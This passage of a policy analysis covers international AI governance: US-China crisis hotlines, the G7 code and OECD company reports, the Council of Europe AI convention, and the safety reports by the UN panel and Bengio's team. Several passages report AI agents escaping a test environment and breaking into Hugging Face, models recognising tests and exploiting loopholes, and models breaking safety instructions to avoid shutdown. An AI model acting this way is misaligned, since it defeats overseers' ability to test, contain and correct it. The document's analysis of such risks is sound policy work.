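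The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. In 1971 the American and Soviet governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. That agreement specified which incidents required notice and how quickly, which the American and Chinese texts of 2026 do not yet do.

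The hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. The two countries set up a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to respond. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained that on the few occasions Americans had used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

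The equipment worked in these cases, but Chinese leaders apparently did not want to talk, or nobody at the other end had permission to. An AI channel that relied on ministers could fail in the same way. Technical staff who already exchange routine messages might find it easier to respond, because answering would not be a political gesture. This is a good argument for the provisional recommendation to use the channel regularly outside emergencies, as the operators in Washington and Moscow did with their hourly tests.

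Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite another precedent, the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides, and they recommend a similar standing dialogue on AI incidents.

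The agreement's history supports them only in part. China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024, which is encouraging, but they had stopped for 20 months when relations were at their worst and the risk of a misunderstanding was probably highest. A dialogue on AI would need some protection from such breaks, perhaps a promise to keep the incident channel open even if the meetings stop.

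### How far each side wants to go

The American government has set a firm limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". As Stan reports, Kratsios also rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for AI, consistent with American objections to AI rules at the G20. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulations meant to control or suppress superintelligence.

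An incident channel fits easily within that limit, since a warning does not require a regulator or a common rule. Joint work on testing comes closer to exceeding it. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, the question of what to do when a model fails would soon come up, and an answer that applied in both countries would begin to look like governance.

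Chinese officials want the talks to be part of wider international cooperation on AI governance. On 28 September the government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Guo had said in May that the two countries should work together to improve AI governance for the benefit of the whole international community. In mid-November, another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, again called for international cooperation on governance, as EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* reports. China is also leading a new organisation for AI cooperation, through which it can pursue wider rules while keeping the talks with Washington narrow.

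The two governments can therefore agree on a channel without agreeing on what it might lead to. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The AP report, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit. Wang's reading is plausible, but the two governments have not yet created the institutions it implies.

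Even a channel that worked perfectly would link only two governments. If runaway agents from an American or Chinese company were attacking a bank in Shanghai and hospitals in Brazil, the US and China could warn each other within the hour, but neither would have promised to tell Brazil.

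## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD's company reports

The G7 has asked companies for public descriptions of their safety work, rather than private warnings like those the American and Chinese governments plan to give each other. Its leaders announced a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, and later had the OECD set up regular reporting on it. Companies and other organisations had filed 60 reports by the end of November 2026, while the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds never reached the reporting stage.

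### The principles and the code

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, as systems like ChatGPT were spreading quickly. That October, they welcomed two texts for organisations that develop advanced AI (G7, 2023). The guiding principles briefly list 11 actions developers should take, and the code of conduct describes the same actions in more detail. In December, the G7 extended the principles to everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI systems.

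Under the code, developers should look for risks before release, watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. They should also have a risk management policy, protect their models from theft, label AI-made content where they can, and take care over training data. The remaining actions are to invest in safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, and support technical standards.

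The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes its provisions as "voluntary guidance". Unlike the companies' commitments at Seoul, it does not ask developers to set a level of risk at which they would stop. Governments may apply the code in their own ways, and they did not commit to making companies follow it.

Japan launched a Friends Group in May 2024 for other countries that support the process. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by an advocacy group that takes part in the process, lists 66 countries and regions in the group as of March 2026, and 38 companies and organisations in a separate Partners' Community. Governments that join the Friends Group express support for the principles but accept no obligation to regulate.

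### How a report gets published

In March 2024, at Trento in Italy, G7 ministers called for a way to monitor how developers applied the code. The OECD tried out a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, and opened the final version on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. It had 39 questions in seven sections:

- finding and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
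- publishing information about advanced systems
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- labelling AI-made content
- research on safety and social risks
- benefits to people and the world

The questions range from broad ones, such as how an organisation classifies risks, to specific ones, such as whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

An organisation fills in the form and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the whole report on OECD.AI under the organisation's name.

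The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for failing to report for over a year, giving inaccurate information, or acting inconsistently with its report. But OECD staff do not investigate, so they would have to learn of a false answer from somebody else.

Organisations can file a report only if their country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026 this rule excluded organisations from as many as 13 Friends Group countries, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by two American research organisations. Kenya was one of these countries, so its developers could not report even though its government supports the code and belongs to the Network. The United Arab Emirates was another, so the Technology Innovation Institute, which made the Seoul commitments,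 could not report either.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Its member governments supported practical projects by experts, and it had research centres in Montreal and Paris. The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat but also had its own groups of officials working on AI, many of them from the same countries.

In July 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI merged their AI work under the partnership's name. The new body began with 44 countries, the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Those six now take part on equal terms with OECD members in a single programme of work. The OECD says the programme includes making the company reports easier to use, studying AI agents, and contributing to the Trusted AI Commons from the New Delhi summit. India's membership makes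 Indian companies eligible to report, and the technology company Infosys has done so twice.

The merger is a rare case of governments combining two AI bodies rather than adding a third. At Bletchley, ministers had only noted that such organisations might complement each other. The partnership probably lost some independence, since its work now runs through the OECD. The merger also did not bring in China, which had belonged to neither body.

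### Who has reported and who has not

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and the total for that year reached 25. It launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, HAIP 2.0, in May 2026. The table shows the number of reports on the OECD list at the end of November 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 25 | 35 |
| From the United States | 7 | 7 |
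| From Japan | 9 | 8 |
| From France | 0 | 10 |
| From other countries | 9 | 10 |
| From organisations that had reported in 2025 | – | 16 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026. Google reported in 2025, and the one unnamed American entry in the 2026 list is almost certainly Google's. Amazon reported only in 2025.

Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have never reported. No Chinese developer appears in the list. China seems to meet none of the conditions for eligibility, so companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba probably could not take part.

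The growth in 2026 came mostly from organisations that do not build frontier models. The new participants include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. A South Korean school has reported twice. The OECD redesigned the questionnaire to attract small companies and organisations that use other people's models. Their reports may be useful to their customers, but the G7 wrote the code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", and the number of these developers taking part has hardly changed.

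The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use the new version, among them Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank. Fewer than half had filed a report by the end of November. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the others are not formally late.

### What a foreign government can learn from one answer

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a five-paragraph answer to the question of how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. The company used people and automated tools to attack its models in search of faults. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. Some had access several months before the launch. The report also names the American and British institutes, METR and Apollo Research as outside bodies that helped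 to assess its models.

An official in Indonesia deciding whether civil servants may use ChatGPT would learn from this answer that outsiders tested the model and whom to ask for more, but not whether Indonesian was among the 45 languages, what the testers found, or what result would have stopped the launch. The answer links to OpenAI's safety reports, which contain some of the findings but were already public. GPT-4o was also 11 months old when the answer was published.

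Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same. The website may well contain more detail than OpenAI's five paragraphs, but Anthropic can change it at any time, so readers cannot be sure it still shows what the company meant to report in April 2025.

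The official therefore gets a convenient guide to public information and a dated statement that the company has vouched for. The statement has some value because a company that makes a false one loses credibility if caught and, in some countries, may break consumer protection law. But the official needs more than this statement to judge whether the model is safe.

### What the analyses found

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the first reports for the OECD. Summarising their work, the OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including attacking their own models and using AI tools to help explain a model's behaviour. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) wrote that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure, and that the organisations often mentioned EU law as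 an influence on their policies.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports were hard to compare because they ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered particular models while others covered a whole company. Most answers were general and difficult to verify. Organisations often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned, and rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some of the big developers relied heavily on their published policies and were vague about how these worked in practice, even though they had the most staff to write detailed answers.

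The questionnaire was partly to blame, since many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. The 2026 version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count the responses, although these are still only companies' claims about themselves. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that filed between June and September build or use AI agents. Twenty of these described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing everything an agent could reach, such as its tools, data and connected systems, as well as the model itself.

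### Does publicity improve conduct?

Supporters of the reports argue that companies behave better when they have to explain themselves in public. In writing a report, managers can discover that nobody is responsible for some risk. Customers can use the published reports to compare suppliers, and companies can copy each other's methods. Participants told Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that the process had brought internal benefits. A Salesforce article, OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, makes the commercial case.

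This evidence comes mainly from companies that chose to take part and have an interest in looking responsible. No published study seems to have compared their conduct before and after reporting. The argument also depends on outsiders being able to tell good practice from bad, but Bogen and colleagues recount that participating companies objected when University of Tokyo researchers suggested scoring or ranking the reports. Companies also help write the questions. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft contributed to the task force that developed the 2026 version.

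An accident in 2026 showed the limits of written assurances. In its 2025 report, OpenAI described testing some models in secure environments with restricted access, logs and monitoring. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. That description may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but readers could not tell from it whether such an environment would hold. The OECD published OpenAI's next report in October, and there is no public sign that the OECD considered removing the company from the list.

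*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the British research group GovAI, points out that voluntary investigations of the break-in were too limited in scope to answer important questions. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and although OpenAI notified the EU, European rules do not require an independent investigation. Compulsory reporting, which CAIDP and others want, therefore helps only if the threshold is low enough and somebody checks the facts. Governments are now discussing incident reporting among the guardrails for a wider agreement.

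Publicity probably does some good in companies whose safety procedures are new or disorganised. It is unlikely to restrain a leading developer that already publishes a great deal and faces strong pressure to release its next model. Companies could easily improve their reports by marking the parts that an independent auditor has checked, as Bogen and colleagues recommend.

European regulators could provide another check. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a study by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in the 2026 version touch on requirements in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, so companies can reuse their EU paperwork for the OECD. The EU's AI Office could compare a company's public answers with the confidential evidence the office holds, and ask about any difference. Nobody has given it that task, but it has legal powers that the OECD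 lacks.

### The position in late 2026

The reporting has continued through four G7 presidencies. Japan produced the code, Italy had the OECD design the reports, Canada asked for more readable results, and France hosted the launch of the new version. It helped that the G7 gave the work to the OECD, which has permanent staff, unlike the AI summits. The OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

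G7 digital ministers discussed the security of frontier AI again in an online meeting on 20 October 2026. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reported that the chair issued a statement that included creating a high-level group of specialists as one option. The ministers have not yet created one.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Its government objects to global governance of AI, but it may well let the voluntary company reports continue, because they need no regulator and many of the best-known companies that submit them are American. It would probably be less willing to accept a specialist group that judged American models.

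## The Council of Europe convention

A government does not break international law if a company on its territory ignores the G7 code. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has tried to go further with a treaty. Governments began signing its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI, but in late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, so it did not yet bind any of them.

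### What the parties must do

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political texts that inspired the negotiations. The Bletchley signatories were mainly concerned about the most capable models, but the convention covers AI of any capability that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A typical case is a simple program that ranks applicants for public housing.

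The full text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), has "shall" where the Declaration has "resolve". Each party must:

- protect human rights and democratic processes when people develop or use AI
- follow seven principles, which include transparency, equality, privacy and reliability
- give people the information they need to contest important decisions made with AI, and a way to complain
- assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, with testing before first use "where appropriate"
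- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it thinks incompatible with human rights
- appoint an independent body to oversee compliance

If a welfare agency used AI to decide who gets a disability benefit, it would have to document how it used the system and tell a rejected applicant enough to challenge the decision. If the applicant discussed the claim with a chatbot, the government would have to try to ensure that the applicant knew it was not a person.

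These duties leave governments a lot of discretion. The parties promise to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country with suitable laws may have to change very little. The drafters also accept "non-legally binding measures" as a way to comply, so a government may be able to fulfil its binding duty by issuing voluntary guidance.

The convention also addresses how it fits with other agreements, a question the Bletchley signatories had left open. It takes its definition of AI from the OECD so that governments can use the same terms under the convention and at the OECD. Parties may also apply other agreements on the same subject if they are consistent with the convention's purpose.

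### The choice over private companies

The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's rules to companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which already binds companies. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

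Many critics dislike how the convention treats companies. Before its adoption, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted member states to apply it fully to companies when they ratified. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argued that the unclear duty regarding companies made the law less predictable, an especially serious problem because companies do so much of the work on AI. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treatment of companies partly to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty. Treating public and private actors differently probably made it easier for countries without a general AI law to sign.

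The drafters replied that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, so every party has to take some measure. The drafters also expect governments that choose the looser option to do more as their regulation develops. This answers the worry that a party could do nothing, but uncertainty remains because the drafters also count voluntary measures. A government could reasonably argue that the safety frameworks companies promised at Seoul already fulfil its duty.

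### National security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

The drafters say that the national security clause, which Opinio Juris called a "blanket exemption", exempts an activity only as far as it really concerns national security, and that ordinary police work normally stays within the treaty. If an intelligence service and a housing office bought the same system for analysing personal data, the housing office would still have to follow the treaty's rules. Other human rights treaties still apply to the exempt activities, so any interference with someone's rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

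That is a good answer for systems with several uses. It is less convincing for secret programmes, because each government first judges what its own security requires, and outsiders may never learn enough to dispute that judgement.

### Who checks compliance

The treaty's main supervisory body is the Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a representative. It will discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes. Each party must send it a report within two years of joining and then at regular intervals. The Conference will adopt rules of procedure within a year of the treaty entering into force, but it has no fixed timetable for meetings.

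The Conference of the Parties cannot fine a party or order it to change a law. Its recommendations are not binding, though the drafters expect parties to consider them in good faith. Two parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and neither can take the other to court without its consent.

The convention relies more on supervision within each country. National oversight bodies must be impartial and have the powers, expertise and money they need, but the explanatory report allows them to sit inside government departments, where a minister may find it easier to pressure them. People in the Council of Europe's member states can also take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

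Enforcement is therefore weak compared with the EU's power to fine developers. It is still stronger than anything in the summit declarations, since a party that never filed a report would be breaking international law. A party could leave fairly quickly, because withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. Leaving the non-binding technology deal between Britain and the United States takes longer.

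### From signature to obligation

A signature shows that a government supports the treaty and may intend to join. To become bound, the government must get any domestic approval it needs and then deposit a document of ratification with the Council of Europe's Secretary General. Even then, it has no obligations until enough others have done the same.

| Condition for entry into force | Position in late October 2026 |
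|---|---|
| Five ratifications | One, by the EU on 15 May 2026 |
| At least three by Council of Europe member states | None, because the EU is not a member state |
| Three months, then the first day of the next month | Not started |

The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to a later notice from the Council of Europe (2026).

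Four more ratifications would be enough if at least three came from member states. If Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain ratified, the last of them on 20 January 2027, the three months would end on 20 April and the convention would bind those four countries and the EU from 1 May. If Canada, Japan, Uruguay and the United States ratified instead, there would also be five ratifications, but the convention would not enter into force because none of those countries is a member state. A country that ratified after entry into force would have its own three-month wait.

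Some websites misreport the treaty's status. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reported that Britain, France and Norway were among the countries that had ratified and that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025. That date would have required a fifth ratification in July 2025, but the first, by the EU, came in May 2026, and France has not signed. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office keeps the authoritative record. The organisation's overview of the treaty lists the EU as the only party, and so does the Dutch record.

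None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, probably because the EU joined on behalf of the whole bloc. This makes the second condition, that three Council of Europe members ratify, harder to meet. All 27 EU states belong to the Council of Europe, so the three ratifications will most likely have to come from its other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

China was not among the negotiators and cannot sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other countries to join, but only if every existing party agrees. This rule makes the convention plurilateral in practice, although the negotiators wanted a "globally applicable" framework. China is instead leading an organisation with its own founding treaty.

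### What it takes to ratify

Even the EU, which had already passed its AI Act, took almost two years to go from proposing to sign the treaty to ratifying it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) to sign the treaty is dated 26 June 2024. The European Parliament consented to ratification in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty two months later.

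Switzerland is further from ratifying. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and ordered a draft law by the end of 2026, according to CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*. The convention does not directly bind Swiss companies or give people claims they can take to court, so Mondaq's *No Swiss AI Act* predicts changes to Swiss law on matters such as transparency and risk assessment. The government is also reviewing where public authorities use AI and what risks this creates, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Parliament must then pass the law, and opponents could try to force a referendum.

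Some of the Swiss measures will not be laws. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a meeting on implementing the treaty through voluntary industry pledges, codes of ethics and technical standards. Switzerland could therefore spend years ratifying the treaty and still leave companies with partly voluntary rules.

The AI convention may still attract many parties after a slow start, as the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 did. That convention also required five ratifications and took more than four years to enter into force, but it now has 55 parties, including Argentina, Mexico and Morocco. However, AI is changing much faster than databases did in the 1980s, and every party must accept any amendment to the AI convention.

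### How far the duties reach frontier AI

The convention does not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control, but its duties could cover some of these dangers indirectly. The parties must assess and reduce risks to human rights, and a model that helped someone release a deadly virus would threaten the right to life. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act on a known risk of an explosion at a rubbish tip. The court might make a similar finding against a government that ignored good evidence that a model was dangerous.

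The treaty sets no threshold for when a model is too dangerous, and each party decides for itself whether a use should be banned. Two governments could therefore see the same test results and reach opposite conclusions without either breaching the treaty.

The passage most relevant to loss of control is in the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. It calls for human oversight where AI makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, including, where appropriate, "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The drafters wrote this for cases like the disability benefit, though it would be a sensible rule for any powerful agent.

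The research exemption leaves a larger gap, because a model can become dangerous before its developer releases it. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could have argued that its tests were isolated and posed no risk to outsiders. After the break-in, the testing had clearly affected outsiders, so a party could argue that the exemption no longer applied. The treaty would therefore be easiest to apply after the harm had happened, and it would not cover a military model at any stage.

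The duty to share information may be more useful. Parties "shall, as appropriate," exchange information about serious effects of AI on human rights, including risks that arise in companies or in research, even exempt research. This duty is firmer than the Network's wording on sharing test results, though a reluctant government could use "as appropriate" to justify not sharing. The duty probably would not have obliged the United States to warn other parties about the cryptography flaws, because it could have relied on the national security exemption.

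A treaty written for frontier AI would need more specific duties, which is one reason why some people have proposed one.

### The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan

Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, as the Paris summit ended. By late October 2026, none of the four had ratified or declared how it would deal with private companies. They can still make that declaration when they ratify.

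For now, their signatures commit them to little. A signatory doesn't have to pass laws or send reports, but under the law of treaties it should not act to defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

Britain is the only one of the four whose ratification would count towards the three required from member states. Japan might find ratification fairly easy, because its 2025 AI law relies mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation, which could qualify as an "other appropriate measure". Canada's main AI bill lapsed in January 2025, so the government would have to decide whether to propose a new one or rely on existing laws.

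The United States is the least likely to join. President Biden's administration signed the convention, but the current administration objects to global governance of AI, and a treaty normally needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Dutch record does not show a withdrawal of the US signature. If the convention entered into force without the United States, American developers would still have to follow the AI Act when they sold models in the EU.

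## Scientific assessments and the United Nations dialogue

Governments that join the Council of Europe's convention will have to assess the risks of AI systems, but most lack the experts to judge the most capable models. The Bletchley signatories hoped to supply "the best science available for policy making", and two international groups of scientists now summarise the research for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 summit commissioned. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments discussed its first findings in Geneva in July 2026 at a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

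### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the Safety Report from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that more than 70 experts had contributed, including 32 nominated by countries, and that the report made no policy recommendations, as requested. The first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio presented it in Paris on 6 February, just before the summit there, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

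The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Partly to complement the new UN Panel, it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered. Groups rarely leave subjects to one another deliberately, though they would need to do so quite often to fulfil the Bletchley promise of complementary arrangements.

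The second edition covers malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year.

A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the team then sends a combined draft to three sets of reviewers: experts nominated by governments and international organisations, senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and companies and civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition.

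The governments' nominees give only technical feedback, which the writers adopt "where appropriate". China's nominee, for example, could object that a passage on downloadable models was unfair but could not block it. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

The 2026 edition names 29 countries that nominated reviewers, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 29 are Mexico, New Zealand and every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 except the United States.

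### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly founded the Panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add briefs on particular themes. They may not deal with military AI.

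The UN chose the members in three steps. Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call for candidates, who had to disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). Guterres then recommended a list of 40, balanced by region and gender, with no more than two people from any country or employer. Finally, the General Assembly voted on the list.

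The General Assembly voted on the panel's membership in February 2026 because the United States insisted on a vote. It approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as an Associated Press story in The Republic noted. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank might create a conflict of interest. Two of the members are American, and China and Germany also have two each.

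The members first met in March and released their preliminary report on 1 July. It covers much more than the Safety Report does, including farming, schools, children's rights and neglected languages. One example concerns Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A machine translator turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A clinic manager in Ethiopia would probably find this example more useful than a chapter on frontier models.

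The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows signs of haste in places. Its executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but the chapter on the economy uses 1940 for the same comparison. The panel's members call the text preliminary and plan a comprehensive report for 2027.

### How the two compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
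|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose AI; since 2026, only emerging risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Writers | A team of more than 30 under Bengio | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN University staff |
| Governments' role | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| Agreement behind the text | Need not reflect every contributor's view | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point |
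| Staff and support | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal | A UN office; donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

The Safety Report and the Panel both depend on a few backers. British civil servants make up most of the Safety Report's secretariat, so the report could be at risk if the British government lost interest. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", which left the Panel needing donations, though these must be public.

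The two groups also share people. Bengio is co-chair of the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The overlap helps the groups avoid duplicating work but also gives Bengio unusual influence over what governments hear about AI risk.

Some researchers doubt that the Panel is independent enough. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three others whose title states that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The preliminary report's short account of how they worked mentions more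 than 60 online meetings but no outside review of the draft. Consultation with external experts is to come later.

The members also came close to giving policy advice when they called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, scientists and developers. They may be right, but readers who already distrust the UN will notice that the suggestion came from a UN body.

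### What they found on loss of control

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report found broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control, but experts disagreed widely about whether that would change within several years. The 2026 edition treated loss of control as a kind of malfunction. It reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before releasing a model.

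In July, the Panel went further and concluded that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act. It cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also described a possible feedback loop. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make the systems harder to control. Bengio said at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves (United Nations (2026)).

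The Panel's evidence is uneven. Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to resist shutdown, but they give little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary use. To support its statement that methods of control remain underdeveloped, the United Nations report cites a theoretical paper from 2015, written years before the current type of model existed. The conclusion is still sound. That same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. This incident is stronger evidence than the laboratory tests because it affected a real company.

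The Panel and the Safety Report therefore agree that developers cannot fully rely on current tests. The Panel puts more emphasis on the lack of a remedy, while the Safety Report has been more explicit about how much experts disagree. Neither sets a level of risk at which a developer should stop, since both avoid recommending policy.

### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio also sits on the steering committee of a third project, which identifies priorities for AI safety research. On 18 and 19 May 2026 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries to discuss these priorities. The meeting led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which updates a 2025 version. They present it as a complement to the Safety Report and "not a policy document".

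The three projects differ in how they address AI models that recognise when they are being tested. The Safety Report documents the problem for policymakers. The UN Panel explains why it matters to a government that depends on developers' own test results. The Singapore group lists possible solutions for researchers to study, such as removing the clues that reveal a test, watching for suspicious behaviour during it, and giving outside testers secure access to the model. On loss of control, the group also wants researchers to define clear red lines and find ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

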